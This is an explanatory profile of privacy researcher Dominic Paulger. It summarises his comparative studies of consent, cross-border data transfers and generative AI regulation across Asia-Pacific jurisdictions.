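# Dominic Paulger: career and work on Asia-Pacific data protection and AI policy

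## Education, earlier jobs and positions at the Future of Privacy Forum

Dominic Paulger is a policy researcher with legal training at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a non-profit in Washington, D.C., that studies privacy and data policy. He is Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China in its Singapore office. Most of his published work compares how jurisdictions in the Asia-Pacific region (APAC) regulate personal data and, since 2023, artificial intelligence. Hong Kong and Macau count as separate jurisdictions from mainland China because they have their own legal systems.

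Personal data is information about an identifiable person, such as a medical file or a list of purchases linked to a name. Many data protection laws require an organisation to have a legal basis, meaning a ground that the law accepts, before it "processes" such data, which includes collecting, using or disclosing it. The person's consent is the most familiar legal basis, but performing a contract with that person or obeying another law may also count. The public body that enforces the rules is called a data protection authority, such as Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission.

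Further conditions often apply when personal data is sent from one jurisdiction to another, which is called a cross-border transfer. Without these conditions, a company could escape its home law by moving the data abroad.

A voluntary framework is guidance that a government asks organisations to follow without legally requiring it. Governments can also issue guidance on a law before it takes effect. In December 2014, Hong Kong's privacy commissioner issued a practical guide to a section of the territory's 1995 privacy ordinance that forbids transfers of personal data abroad unless the exporter meets one of several conditions. That section had still not come into force in May 2020, according to the Asian Business Law Institute's *Transferring Personal Data in Asia* (2020), a paper on which Paulger worked before he joined FPF.

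### Education and first jobs

Paulger has a B.A. from King's College London and a J.D. from Singapore Management University, according to his Future of Privacy Forum staff biography, *Dominic Paulger*. A J.D., or Juris Doctor, is a professional law degree for graduates, not a research doctorate. The years of both degrees and the subject of his B.A. are not public. His biographies contain nothing about admission to the bar, which a law degree alone does not confer.

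One of Paulger's two jobs before FPF was as a research assistant at the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), a Singapore non-profit that promotes the convergence of Asian business laws. He worked for Clarisse Girot, who led ABLI's work on data privacy. Girot has a doctorate in comparative law and had earlier advised the president of the French data protection authority.

His other job was in the Global Public Policy team of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he developed "strategic advocacy positions" and materials to educate policymakers about data and the digital economy in Asia. The company had a direct stake in the subject, since a cloud provider stores customers' data in many countries and has to build or rent local capacity where the law requires data to stay in the country. His biographies mention no documents published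 under his name from that period.

Public records don't show when either job started or ended, or which came first. The only firm date is May 2020, when ABLI published the transfer paper and thanked him in it.

### The 2020 paper on data transfers

The paper came out of a project that Singapore's Chief Justice, Sundaresh Menon, proposed in a January 2016 speech. Menon observed that data privacy laws had multiplied but were far from uniform in Asia, and suggested convergence as a subject for applied study. The Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI), which he chairs, took up the project. According to ABLI's history of the project, *Convergence of Laws and Frameworks for Cross-border Personal Data Transfers in Asia*, the institute chose 17 experts in July 2017 to map the transfer rules of 14 jurisdictions: Australia, China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia, Japan, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, the Philippines,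 Singapore, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam.

The experts' reports appeared as a free compendium in May 2018. The Singapore Academy of Law, ABLI's parent body, described the commercial concern behind them in its press release *Charting the inconsistencies and gaps in Asian data protection laws* (2018): businesses faced different standards in each country, and some might have to pay for local data centres in China, Vietnam and Indonesia. India's Supreme Court referred to the compendium that September in its judgment on Aadhaar, the national identity system.

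*Transferring Personal Data in Asia*, which Girot edited, examined how lawmakers and regulators in the same 14 jurisdictions could make their transfer rules clearer and more compatible. ABLI built a table of the laws and bills as they stood on 28 May 2020, showing whether each jurisdiction's law accepted a given route for sending data abroad. The possible entries were yes, no, uncertain and "conceivable", which meant that the regulator could settle the matter by issuing guidance.

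The basic rules on transferring data abroad differed considerably. Japan and South Korea generally prohibited transfers, with consent as the main exception. Macau, Malaysia and Thailand first considered whether the destination protected data adequately. Australia allowed transfers in principle, but an Australian company had to take reasonable steps, usually through a contract, to ensure that the foreign recipient respected Australia's privacy principles, and it was liable for the recipient's breaches.

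Under China's Cybersecurity Law of 2016, a contract that satisfied the Australian rule would not have been enough on its own. Network operators in principle needed a person's informed consent to pass their data to any third party, at home or abroad. Operators of "critical information infrastructure" also had to store personal information inside China, and could export it only for business needs and after a security assessment by the authorities.

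ABLI did not try to argue such differences away. Where a state restricts transfers for reasons of national security, or to give its police access to data, the paper calls full convergence "unrealistic". Its proposals aim at the laws whose purposes already overlap:

- **Contracts** were the most promising route. Regulators could agree on a common set of clauses covering, among other things, liability, complaints and the remedies open to the people whose data had moved.
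- **Consent** suited only residual cases and never recurrent or systematic transfers. Lawmakers should put other safeguards on an equal footing with it.
- **Certification and binding corporate rules** (internal rules that a multinational group commits itself to follow everywhere) had room to grow. Most of the 14 jurisdictions already recognised the latter, though ABLI wanted to know first whether companies in Asia had any demand for them.
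- **Localisation laws**, which require data to stay in the country, should define the data they cover in a closed list and make clear whether keeping a copy at home is enough.

ABLI had reservations about the popular idea that exporters should judge for themselves whether a foreign country protects data well enough. It thought this was unrealistic in practice, especially as most laws gave no criteria. It also wanted any transfer mechanism to be legally binding, preserve the protections of the home law, keep people's rights enforceable overseas and be effectively supervised. Much of this could be done without a new statute. For instance, where a law already required "reasonable steps", a regulator could confirm that a certificate was enough.

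The paper's account of the law was well supported. Data protection authorities in eight jurisdictions commented on it or clarified their own rules. None of the eight came from China, India, Indonesia or Vietnam, the four jurisdictions that ABLI singled out for sweeping localisation requirements, so the paper had the least official input where the law was hardest to determine. Private lawyers and academics from those countries did contribute. The comparison also left out most rules specific to banking, health and other sectors. The chapter arguing that convergence would benefit companies, regulators and individuals relies on reasoning and gives no figures for compliance costs or for what people lost through gaps in protection.

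According to FPF's biography, Paulger contributed to the publication. In the acknowledgements, the Asian Business Law Institute (ABLI) wrote that the review "was edited with the invaluable assistance of Dominic Paulger", and took responsibility for the content. The separate list of individual contributors does not include him. The proposals are therefore ABLI's, and no passage can be identified as his. Still, the paper shares its subject and method with his first large study at FPF, which also compared the same 14 jurisdictions provision by provision.

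### FPF's Singapore office

In January 2021, FPF gave the paper one of its Privacy Papers for Policymakers awards. In August, it opened its Asia-Pacific office in Singapore and appointed Girot to lead it, as it announced in *FPF Launches Asia-Pacific Region Office*. The same month, ABLI and FPF announced their cooperation, which let the convergence project continue across both organisations.

In an interview with the Future of Privacy Forum when the office opened, Girot said that Asian legislatures were passing and revising privacy laws at an unprecedented pace, and that the results varied so much that companies struggled to comply across the region and regulators struggled to cooperate. She expected most jurisdictions to be equally uneasy with a model that treats privacy purely as a human right and one concerned only with trade and consumers. She said the office could act as a "universal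 adapter" between them by offering analysis and informal meetings.

Girot did not stay long, and in July 2022 FPF named Josh Lee Kok Thong managing director for the region, a post he still holds (Future of Privacy Forum, *FPF Announces new APAC Director*, 2022). Lee had spent three years at Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission, where he helped draft the country's voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for companies that use artificial intelligence. Girot knew him from his time in government and had put him in touch with FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky. Asked about his plans in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Meet Josh Lee Kok Thong, FPF Asia Pacific's Managing Director*, Lee put continuity first and mentioned the reports on consent in 14 jurisdictions that the office was then publishing with ABLI. Paulger was already working on those reports, so the change of director did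 not interrupt them.

Companies active in the region can join a membership council that advises on the office's activities, and the Singapore law firm Rajah & Tann agreed to host the office when it opened. FPF's published descriptions of the office don't give fees or other amounts. In *The Asia-Pacific Team*, FPF promises strict neutrality and says it does not lobby or represent its members' interests. This is FPF's own account of itself, which is relevant when its researchers recommend something that member companies would also welcome, such as easier transfers or less reliance on consent, though a shared interest does not make a recommendation wrong.

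### Titles since 2022

How and when Paulger joined FPF is not public. He was there by May 2022, when *Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data (China report)* (Paulger and Dorwart, 2022) gave his title as Policy Manager. If he joined the Singapore office directly, he did so within about nine months of its opening.

Paulger remained a policy manager for at least two years. That title appears in Paulger (2022), in *Balancing Organizational Accountability and Privacy Self-Management in Asia-Pacific*, his November 2022 comparison of legal bases, and in FPF's May 2024 report on generative AI. He published an article on Singapore's regulation of online platforms in AsiaGlobal Online in June 2023, and the magazine's author page, *Dominic Paulger*, also lists him as a policy manager. The first sign of a promotion is his speaker profile from the International Association of Privacy Professionals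 (IAPP), *Dominic Paulger*, which was online by 22 December 2024.

Paulger's job title included "China" by July 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) used the longer title that month for its *PETs Deep Dive Session*, a workshop he helped to run on privacy-enhancing technologies, which are technical methods for using data while exposing less of it. FPF used it again a year later in its programme for the Singapore Data Festival, a week of events that the city's data protection authority co-hosted from 20 to 24 July 2026.

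| Date | Title | Document |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Policy Manager (APAC) | Paulger and Dorwart, report on China |
| November 2022 | Policy Manager | Paulger, comparison of legal bases |
| June 2023 | Policy manager for Asia-Pacific | AsiaGlobal Online, author page with an article of that month |
| May 2024 | Policy Manager | FPF report on generative AI |
| By 22 December 2024 | Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific | IAPP, speaker profile |
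| July 2025 | Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China | Future of Privacy Forum, workshop listing |
| July 2026 | Deputy Director for Asia-Pacific and China | Future of Privacy Forum, festival programme |

These are the dates of the documents, and the appointments themselves may have been earlier. He was probably promoted to deputy director between May and December 2024. It is harder to date the addition of China to his title, because some later documents still used the shorter one. The slides for a panel at an Australian and New Zealand conference in 2025, IAPP's *Bridging Privacy Divides*, still call him "Deputy Director, Asia-Pacific". The festival programme is the latest dated listing, and his undated FPF staff page gives the same title.

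According to the same staff page, he researches data protection and emerging technologies and runs FPF's projects across the region. He also speaks to practitioners, and IAPP lists four of his conference sessions in 2024 and 2025, including one on cross-border transfers and one on what Australia's privacy amendments meant for its neighbours.

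## Comparing consent and data transfer rules, 2022 to 2023

Paulger's first large study at FPF was *Balancing Organizational Accountability and Privacy Self-Management in Asia-Pacific*, which FPF and ABLI published in November 2022. In it, Paulger compared the legal bases for processing personal data in the 14 jurisdictions that ABLI's transfer paper had covered. "Privacy self-management" means leaving people to protect their own privacy, mostly by reading notices and choosing whether to consent. Under organisational accountability, the organisation that wants the data must assess and reduce the harm its plans could cause.

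ABLI took up the subject in 2021 because companies, lawyers and regulators in its network had asked for more consistent rules on consent and its alternatives. Companies working across borders often requested consent even where the law did not require it, because they considered it the safest option. One result is "consent fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they agree without thinking.

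### The 14 jurisdiction reports

FPF and ABLI began with a separate report on each jurisdiction. The last came out on 7 September 2022, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Report on Limits of "Consent" in Japan's Data Protection Law* (2022). Each report covers the rules on consent, the legal bases that depend on a risk assessment, and other exceptions in general and sector-specific laws.

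The reports share the title *Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data*. Paulger is the only named author of the 2022 reports on Japan and Macau. He wrote those on China, South Korea and India with Hunter Dorwart, FPF's policy counsel for global privacy, and the one on Singapore with Girot.

His part in the Australian report was smaller. Girot is the sole named author of *Australia Status of Consent for Processing Personal Data* (2022), and Paulger is thanked in the acknowledgements for contributions and editing. He and Elizabeth Santhosh, a law student and FPF intern, wrote the blog post that introduced it, *New Report on Limits of "Consent" in Australia's Data Protection Law*. They also share the byline of FPF's post on New Zealand, *Report on Limits of "Consent" in New Zealand's Data Protection Law* (2022).

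### How the review compares the laws

In the review, Paulger compared the main data protection laws, regulations, and general guidelines from data protection authorities. He left out sensitive personal data, such as health data, which many laws protect more strictly. He also left out laws for particular sectors, such as banking and telecommunications, and did not examine how the rules work in practice unless an authority had published its interpretation.

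These exclusions kept the comparison manageable, but they limit what readers can conclude from its counts. Two laws with the same wording count as a match even if regulators enforce only one of them. Two of the 14 entries also depend on drafts. For Vietnam, Paulger used a draft decree from 2020, and for India he combined rules from 2011 with a draft bill released on 18 November 2022. The 2011 rules cover only sensitive data, which the review otherwise excludes, so India's entry is not strictly comparable with the others.

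Paulger is the review's only named author, though he wrote two introductory pages with Girot, and local lawyers and academics contributed. FPF and ABLI took responsibility for the content but said the views were not necessarily theirs.

### What the laws had in common

All 14 jurisdictions recognise consent as a legal basis, but its role varies. In six, it is one of several equal grounds for collecting, using and disclosing data. In another four, the other grounds cover only some of these activities, and consent is the only ground for the rest. In the remaining four, Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, an organisation doesn't need consent to collect and use ordinary data for its main purpose, but may need it for other activities, such as direct marketing or using the data for a new purpose.

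The table shows the rules as of November 2022, using India's 2011 rules and Vietnam's draft decree. Legitimate interests is the legal basis that lets an organisation process personal data without consent when its lawful interest outweighs the effect on the person.

| Jurisdiction | Role of consent | Implied consent | Legitimate interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Specific activities only | Recognised | Similar rule |
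| China | Sole ground for some activities | Unclear | None |
| Hong Kong | Specific activities only | Rejected for new purposes | Similar rule |
| India | Sole ground for some activities | Rejected | None |
| Indonesia | One of several grounds | Unclear | Express |
| Japan | Specific activities only | Recognised | Similar rule |
| Macau | One of several grounds | Unclear | Express |
| Malaysia | One of several grounds | Unclear | None |
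| New Zealand | Specific activities only | Unclear | Similar rule |
| Philippines | One of several grounds | Rejected | Express |
| Singapore | One of several grounds | Recognised | Express |
| South Korea | Sole ground for some activities | Unclear | Express |
| Thailand | Sole ground for some activities | Rejected | Express |
| Vietnam | One of several grounds | Rejected | None |

Six jurisdictions have an express legitimate interests basis. Paulger reaches a total of ten by adding Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and New Zealand, which have a similar rule. That total is generous, because these four let an organisation collect ordinary data that it needs for its own activities, by lawful and fair methods, without fully weighing its interests against the person's. New Zealand comes closest to a full balancing test, because its law forbids methods that intrude unreasonably on someone's personal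 affairs.

The laws agree much less on what makes consent valid. Paulger found seven express conditions, such as requirements that consent be voluntary, informed and specific, but none applies in all 14 jurisdictions. China has the most conditions, Hong Kong has one and New Zealand has none. Ten jurisdictions require informed consent, but in four of them it is unclear whether a gap in a privacy notice makes the consent invalid or only breaches a separate duty to notify. The rules on withdrawing consent also differ. Indonesia gives an organisation 72 hours to stop processing, while Malaysia requires it to stop at once.

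Paulger also counted 26 grounds for processing data without consent, nine of which exist in only one jurisdiction. He argues that this variation makes compliance more complex and probably more expensive. But seven of the nine are Singapore's, including separate grounds for debt recovery, credit reports and private trusts. Paulger acknowledges that broader grounds may cover the same activities elsewhere. The count therefore partly reflects how finely each legislature divided its list.

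### One company under three laws

Suppose an online shop wants to search its customers' purchase records for signs of payment fraud without asking them first.

In Singapore, the shop can rely on legitimate interests if it first carries out and documents an impact assessment. It has to identify any adverse effect on customers, such as wrongly blocking an order, and take reasonable measures to prevent or reduce it. The shop's interest must outweigh the adverse effect, and the shop must give customers reasonable access to information about this use of their data.

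In South Korea, the shop's interest must be "manifestly superior" to the customers' rights, and the search must relate substantially to that interest and stay within a reasonable scope. This legal basis covers collection and use but not disclosure, so the shop could not rely on it to share a list of suspicious customers with other shops. Singapore's version also covers disclosure.

China has no legitimate interests basis, so the shop would need consent unless another ground applied, such as the search being necessary to perform the customer's contract or fulfil a legal duty. It would need separate consent to share the list.

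Paulger nevertheless considers China the closest to a legitimate interests model among the four jurisdictions without one. Chinese law requires an impact assessment when processing has a major influence on individuals, and this assessment covers many of the same questions as a legitimate interests assessment. New laws or regulations could add further legal grounds for processing. For now, the assessment is an extra duty and does not itself give the shop permission to use the data. One careful assessment might satisfy Singapore's law and support the shop's case in South Korea, but the shop could still lack a legal basis in China.

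### Models for reform and recommendations

Paulger looked for workable reforms in Canada, Singapore and Australia. Canada's privacy commissioner held a consultation in 2016 and decided to keep consent central but make it meaningful again. Guidelines from 2018 call for express consent when the data is sensitive, when people would not reasonably expect the use, or when a meaningful risk of significant harm remains. Otherwise, organisations can rely on implied consent.

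Singapore, whose 2012 law had made consent the central requirement, went further with amendments in 2020 that added a legitimate interests basis and "deemed consent by notification". Deemed consent by notification allows an organisation that expects no adverse effect to tell people its plans and treat their silence as consent after a reasonable period, though not for marketing. The regulator's 2017 proposal for what became the legitimate interests basis required public benefits that clearly outweighed the risks to the individual. The enacted test is easier to meet because the interests of the organisation or another person can be enough.

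Paulger recommends keeping consent as one legal basis among several. Strict, express consent would be necessary only in a minority of situations like those in the Canadian guidelines. Elsewhere, regulators could accept implied consent or an opportunity to opt out. He uses an example from Singapore's regulator in which a spa customer hands over her credit card to pay for a facial. The cashier does not need to ask for consent to process the card number, but the customer's agreement does not extend to marketing.

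He would also keep the existing alternatives to consent, such as emergencies and contracts, and clarify their wording where necessary. Jurisdictions without a legitimate interests basis could add one. Regulators could then agree on common guidelines about which uses normally qualify and how to carry out the assessment. Of the six jurisdictions with an express legitimate interests basis, only the Philippines and Singapore had guidelines explaining the assessment.

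Much of this would not require new legislation, although jurisdictions that reject implied consent would have to change their laws. Paulger suggests putting the detailed conditions for consent in guidelines, which an authority can update more quickly than a legislature can amend a statute. This would also make the conditions easier to weaken.

FPF's press release for the review, *New Report Promotes Accountability-Based Approach to Data Protection in the APAC Region*, described a "new system" that shifts responsibility to the organisations using the data. Paulger's recommendations are more cautious, and he presents many of them as options that regulators "could consider".

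### The case against relying less on consent

The strongest objection to a legitimate interests basis came from the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which investigated digital platforms in 2019. Paulger reports that the ACCC thought the term was so broad and flexible that it would create uncertainty. The ACCC recommended stronger consent requirements as the default. Clifford and Paterson (2020), in *Consumer Privacy and Consent*, considered such reforms timely because people were increasingly worried about how companies gather and use consumers' data.

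A company relying on legitimate interests also has a conflict of interest, because it decides whether its own interest outweighs its customers'. Paulger writes that the model effectively requires organisations to "self-regulate".

The ACCC knew about consent fatigue, but its remedy was to concentrate consent requests on unexpected uses of data. It distinguished a map app that uses someone's location to give directions from one that uses it for targeted advertising.

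Paulger replies by proposing safeguards for the assessment. An organisation would have to identify a lawful and specific interest, consider whether the processing was necessary and look for less invasive methods. It would also consider the sensitivity of the data, the likely harm and its bargaining power over the person. It could then reduce the risk by collecting less data, anonymising it or letting people opt out, and would consider any remaining harm. Paulger adds that organisations could tell people about the processing unless they had a good reason not to.

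These safeguards deal better with the vagueness of legitimate interests than with the conflict of interest, since the organisation still makes the decision. Paulger quotes a rule that lets Brazil's authority ask to see an organisation's impact report, but his own list of safeguards includes nothing equivalent. He also offers regulators a starting point, a European list of possible legitimate interests that includes conventional direct marketing and employee monitoring. He did not study how the laws work in practice, so he has no evidence on whether people are better protected where companies use legitimate interests instead of consent.

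Respondents to a consultation by Australia's Attorney-General's Department "overwhelmingly opposed" a larger role for consent, and 20 of them recommended legitimate interests. In 2021, the department instead proposed a general ban on handling data in ways that are unfair, harmful or outside people's reasonable expectations. Paulger thinks the difference between the two approaches may be only "academic" in practice.

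Singapore's High Court has since considered the limits of deemed consent, another alternative that Paulger recommends in suitable cases. In August 2025, it ruled that the Singapore Kindness Movement, which promotes courtesy, had broken the data protection law by revealing a complainant's identity to the person he had complained about. According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore spotlight on deemed consent under PDPA* (2025), the court emphasised that organisations must meet an overarching standard of reasonableness. Paulger had likewise limited deemed consent to purposes that the person obviously expects and accepts.

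### Changes in the laws since 2022

Several of the review's entries are now out of date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Consent for Processing Personal Data in the Age of AI*, an unsigned update from April 2025, describes developments in six of the jurisdictions.

India passed its Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, though it was not yet in force when the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) summarised it. The act keeps consent as the primary legal basis and adds duties on notice and withdrawal. The 2022 draft that Paulger examined would have allowed regulations to specify other "fair and reasonable" purposes after considering whether an organisation's interests outweighed the effect on people's rights. According to FPF, the act leaves room for alternative legal bases in future.

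Vietnam's decree took effect in July 2023, before the country adopted a fuller data law. Unlike the 2020 draft, it allows processing that is necessary for a contract, which raises the number of jurisdictions with that ground from eight to nine. Indonesia's October 2022 law came too late to be covered in the country's jurisdiction report, but Paulger included it in the review.

South Korea's amended act, in force since September 2023, recognises additional grounds for processing. In July 2025, its regulator published a manual with examples of when businesses can use service-related data without consent, as MLex reported in *South Korea's new privacy manual details data use without consent* (2025). The Philippines issued new guidance on consent in November 2023, partly to reduce consent fatigue. Malaysia's 2024 amendments strengthened enforcement but did not change the legal bases, according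 to the Future of Privacy Forum.

Australia is still considering reform. *Privacy Reform*, a consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, describes a proposed 2026 bill that would broaden the definition of personal information to include anything that "relates to" an identifiable person.

### Data transfers and the August 2022 event report

In the review, Paulger also recommends keeping consent as a legal basis for cross-border transfers. ABLI's 2020 paper had a different emphasis, accepting consent only for residual cases. Australia's rules illustrate the risk of relying on consent. Girot explains that an exporter there can avoid its usual duty to take reasonable steps by warning the person that the duty will no longer apply and obtaining their consent. The Attorney-General's Department had proposed removing this exception.

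Paulger and Dorwart also wrote a report on an event that the Future of Privacy Forum held with Singapore's data protection authority. The event covered data sovereignty, data transfers and data protection, and their impact on artificial intelligence and immersive technology. The Forum published the report on 10 August 2022.

### Singapore's regulation of online platforms

In June 2023, Paulger wrote an article on platform regulation, *Content Concentration*, for the magazine AsiaGlobal Online. The article came from an interview at a workshop, and he gave his views in a personal capacity. He argues that Singapore closely regulates what people can see on online platforms but regulates most other parts of their business more lightly.

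A 2019 Singapore law against online falsehoods lets the government order platforms to publish corrections or block access to material it has identified as false. A platform that refuses can face a fine of up to S$1 million, further daily fines and blocking in Singapore. The 2022 amendments to the broadcasting law require social media services to block "egregious content", which includes material that promotes terrorism or self-harm, stirs up hostility between racial or religious groups, or encourages people to obstruct public health measures.

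By contrast, the government accepted a committee's advice not to classify platform workers as employees, though they would receive injury compensation and retirement contributions.

Paulger attributes this combination to two priorities the government has held since independence in 1965. Singapore is small and has few natural resources, so it tries to attract foreign companies with business-friendly policies. Race riots in the 1960s also left the government with a lasting concern about relations between ethnic and religious groups. He suggests that governments with similar priorities may find the model attractive.

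He describes the laws in specific terms but bases his claims about public opinion on personal experience. He sees no major demand for stricter privacy or competition rules, but cites no survey. He also hardly discusses objections to the government's power to decide what is false. He writes that the 2019 law passed "without issue" after parliamentary hearings that attracted international comment. The magazine illustrated his article with photographs of a 2013 rally at which more than 1,500 people called for less internet regulation.

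## Comparing generative AI rules in five jurisdictions, 2023 to 2024

Generative AI systems produce text, images or other content in response to an instruction. OpenAI brought them to a wide public when it released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In April 2023, FPF's Singapore office began studying how governments in the region were responding. The study ended in May 2024 with a report, *Navigating Governance Frameworks for Generative AI Systems in the Asia-Pacific* (Paulger, 2024), which compared Australia, China, Japan, Singapore and South Korea.

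### Design and scope

FPF held two roundtables for the project. The first was in Singapore on 21 July 2023, held with the city's data protection authority. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF at Singapore PDP Week 2023*, more than 80 people from companies, universities, law firms, international organisations and regulators attended, and Paulger opened it with a presentation on the existing rules. The second was online in October. Both followed the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may use what they hear but not reveal who said it, so readers can't tell which suggestions came from companies and which from regulators.

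Paulger is the report's only named author and takes responsibility for any errors, though six other people reviewed the text or contributed to it. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) launched the report in Seoul on 23 May 2024 with the South Korean law firm Lee & Ko. The programme in FPF's *Report Launch* (2024) lists a presentation of the findings by Josh Lee, followed by a panel of officials, academics and lawyers, along with staff from Google, Meta, Naver and SK Telecom.

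The study covers general laws and guidelines for private organisations that develop or deploy AI. It leaves out public bodies and the rules for particular sectors, such as health care and finance. It also leaves out intellectual property, competition, labour and environmental issues. Of these, intellectual property matters most for developers, because a company with the right to process the personal data on a web page might still infringe the copyright in its text.

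### From voluntary frameworks to binding rules

In May 2024, China was the only one of the five with binding rules specifically for generative AI. Its regulations of January 2023 cover deepfakes and other synthetic media. A second set, in force from August 2023, places duties on service providers throughout the life of a generative AI system, and a technical standard from February 2024 explains how to comply. Paulger writes that the regulations aim to align generative AI services with China's national interests and principles.

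Australia, Japan and Singapore preferred consultation and voluntary frameworks. Australia commissioned expert reports and consulted the public, and by January 2024 its government was considering mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses. Japan worked through the G7, which it chaired in 2023, and drafted guidelines for businesses. Singapore worked with industry to develop a draft framework and methods for testing AI systems.

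South Korea took a middle course. Its science ministry was working on a general AI law, which had been before the National Assembly since 2021. Meanwhile, its data protection authority, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), issued guidance and acted against individual companies.

The frameworks also divide responsibility differently. Japan's guidelines distinguish between a system's developers, the businesses that deploy it and the people who use it. China's regulations and a position statement from Australia's online safety regulator refer to "service providers" in general. This broad term is awkward for a company that adds someone else's chatbot to its website, because the company can't clean the data the model was trained on.

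### Shared risks and recommended measures

Despite these differences, Paulger found that policymakers in all five jurisdictions had identified the same five risks:

- factual errors, which arise because a model predicts likely words without checking them against the world;
- a lack of transparency about training data, a system's limits and whether content comes from AI;
- inappropriate use of personal data, especially data collected automatically from the internet;
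- malicious use, including fraud, malware, disinformation and synthetic images of child sexual abuse;
- biased or discriminatory output, for instance when the training data reflects old stereotypes or under-represents a group.

All five jurisdictions recommend that organisations adopt internal policies for governing AI and managing its risks, and that they publish documentation such as model cards, which describe a model's capabilities and limitations. At least four recommend impact assessments, data quality checks, privacy management programmes and security measures, including tests before release and monitoring afterwards. At least four also recommend labels or watermarks on AI-generated content, and Paulger later describes support for these as unanimous.

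Many of these measures also appear in the framework that the G7 agreed in December 2023, so Paulger sees room for international alignment. But the documents in which he found this agreement differ greatly in legal force. A Chinese provider breaks the law if it ignores a required measure, whereas some of Australia's and Singapore's proposals were only drafts for comment, which businesses were not necessarily expected to adopt. An Australian company may face no consequence for ignoring a regulator's suggestion.

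The five risks concern systems that already existed. Paulger thinks it "fair to assume" that policymakers had not yet identified every risk, because the technology was advancing so quickly. The main text does not discuss loss of human control over AI or catastrophic harm. But the Future of Privacy Forum's appendix to the report summarises China's voluntary ethical principles of 2021, which call for AI to remain under human control at all times and for people to be able to shut a system down.

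### Training a model on scraped web pages

Outside China, the main binding rules for generative AI were older laws that apply to any technology. Paulger lists consumer, defamation, criminal and online safety laws that could apply to particular harms, but writes most about data protection law. All five jurisdictions have a data protection law and an authority to enforce it, and developers often train models on personal data.

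Suppose a developer copies millions of public web pages to train a language model. One page is a blog post in which a named woman describes her job and her cancer treatment. The developer needs a legal basis for using both facts, but it can hardly ask for her consent because it doesn't know she is in the dataset, has no prior relationship with her and may have no way to contact her. The same is true of everyone else on those pages.

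The table lists the alternatives that Paulger identified as of May 2024. A person's job is ordinary personal data, while a person's illness is sensitive data in the jurisdictions that have a separate rule for sensitive data.

| Jurisdiction | Her job | Her cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No special exception for public data. Collection must be reasonably necessary for the developer's activities, lawful and fair, and asking her directly must be unreasonable or impracticable | Consent, with no exception that generally fits AI training |
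| China | Reasonable use of public data, unless she refuses or the use may significantly affect her rights and interests | Consent |
| Japan | No consent needed for a purpose that the developer has specified and, with some exceptions, told her about | Consent, with exceptions for some public data and some academic research |
| Singapore | Public data exception, or legitimate interests after a risk assessment | No separate consent requirement |
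| South Korea | Legitimate interests, if they clearly take precedence over her rights | Consent |

Singapore's law is the easiest to satisfy for information about the woman's job. The developer need only show that the post was public when it collected the data, and doesn't have to check later whether she has deleted it. In South Korea, the developer has to argue that its interest in building the model clearly outweighs her rights. Paulger expected companies to hesitate to use that argument until the regulator gave guidance. Safeguards against harmful output, such as defamatory claims about real people, would strengthen their case.

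To rely on China's exception, a developer would have to show that training won't significantly affect the person whose data is used. Paulger doubts that this is easy, given several well-known chatbot errors. In April 2023, the Washington Post reported that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment accusation against a law professor and cited an article that did not exist. The same month, an Australian mayor threatened to sue OpenAI over ChatGPT's false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery.

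Sensitive data, such as details of someone's cancer treatment, is a harder problem. Australia, China, Japan and South Korea all require consent to use it, and Paulger found no alternative in Australia, China or South Korea that would cover training a generative model. He concludes that this could prevent organisations in those three countries from using scraped datasets, or expose them to enforcement. The problem affects the whole dataset because a developer can't easily find every mention of somebody's health in millions of pages.

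Paulger may be too optimistic about Japan. He writes that developers would probably have little difficulty there, since the law appears to require only that the data is public. But according to his own summary, the exception for sensitive data applies only if the information was made public by the person concerned, by government or academic bodies, or by certain others. A person's own post about their illness would qualify, but a neighbour's post about it apparently would not.

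Consent is more practical when a developer trains on its users' prompts, because the developer can ask users when they sign up. A company that wants to reuse data it already holds may be able to rely on the original consent if AI training is close enough to the original purpose. Otherwise, it would need to get new consent, find another legal basis or anonymise the data.

### Memorised data, accuracy and erasure

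A developer with a legal basis for training a model may still face problems if the model later reveals personal data. Models sometimes "memorise" passages from their training data and reproduce them, either by accident or in response to a prompt written to extract them. In September 2022, a Californian artist found photographs from her private medical records in a scraped dataset that developers had used to train image generators. All five laws require organisations to protect the personal data they hold, and a leak through a model's output could also trigger a duty to report a breach. Japan requires organisations to tell the regulator within three to five days. Telling the people affected may be impossible if the developer has no contact with them.

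The laws also require organisations to take care to keep personal data accurate, though some duties are stricter than others. Scraped pages contain errors, and a model can produce false statements even when its training data is correct. Italy's data protection authority cited inaccurate data as one reason for temporarily banning ChatGPT in 2023.

People in all five jurisdictions can ask to see and correct their data, and those in China, Japan and South Korea can also ask an organisation to erase it. Removing a row from a customer database is simple, but Paulger explains that tracking one person's information through a trained model is difficult. He doesn't say what an organisation should do if it can't comply, or whether blocking certain output would be enough.

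### Action against OpenAI in Japan and South Korea

Japan's data protection authority issued a notice on the use of generative AI services and a separate message to OpenAI on 2 June 2023. Paulger calls the message an "enforcement decision". The authority's press release, *On Cautions Regarding the Use of Generative AI Services* (2023), uses a milder term meaning a caution or alert. According to Paulger, the notice tells service providers to state clearly why they collect data and to obtain consent before processing users' sensitive data.

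His report dates South Korea's decision against OpenAI to March 2023 in the main text and July 2023 in the appendix. July is correct. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) opened its investigation in March, after a fault in ChatGPT exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details to other users on 20 and 21 March. On 18 April, its chairman told American companies that the authorities were still assessing how OpenAI had used Koreans' data (Park, 2023, *Privacy regulator checks ChatGPT's collection of Korean user data*). The commission announced a fine on 27 July, according to The Asia Business Daily's *User Personal Information Leak*. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Personal Information Protection Commission ruling in an investigation into OpenAI compliance* gives 26 July, possibly because the commission decided on the fine the day before announcing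 it.

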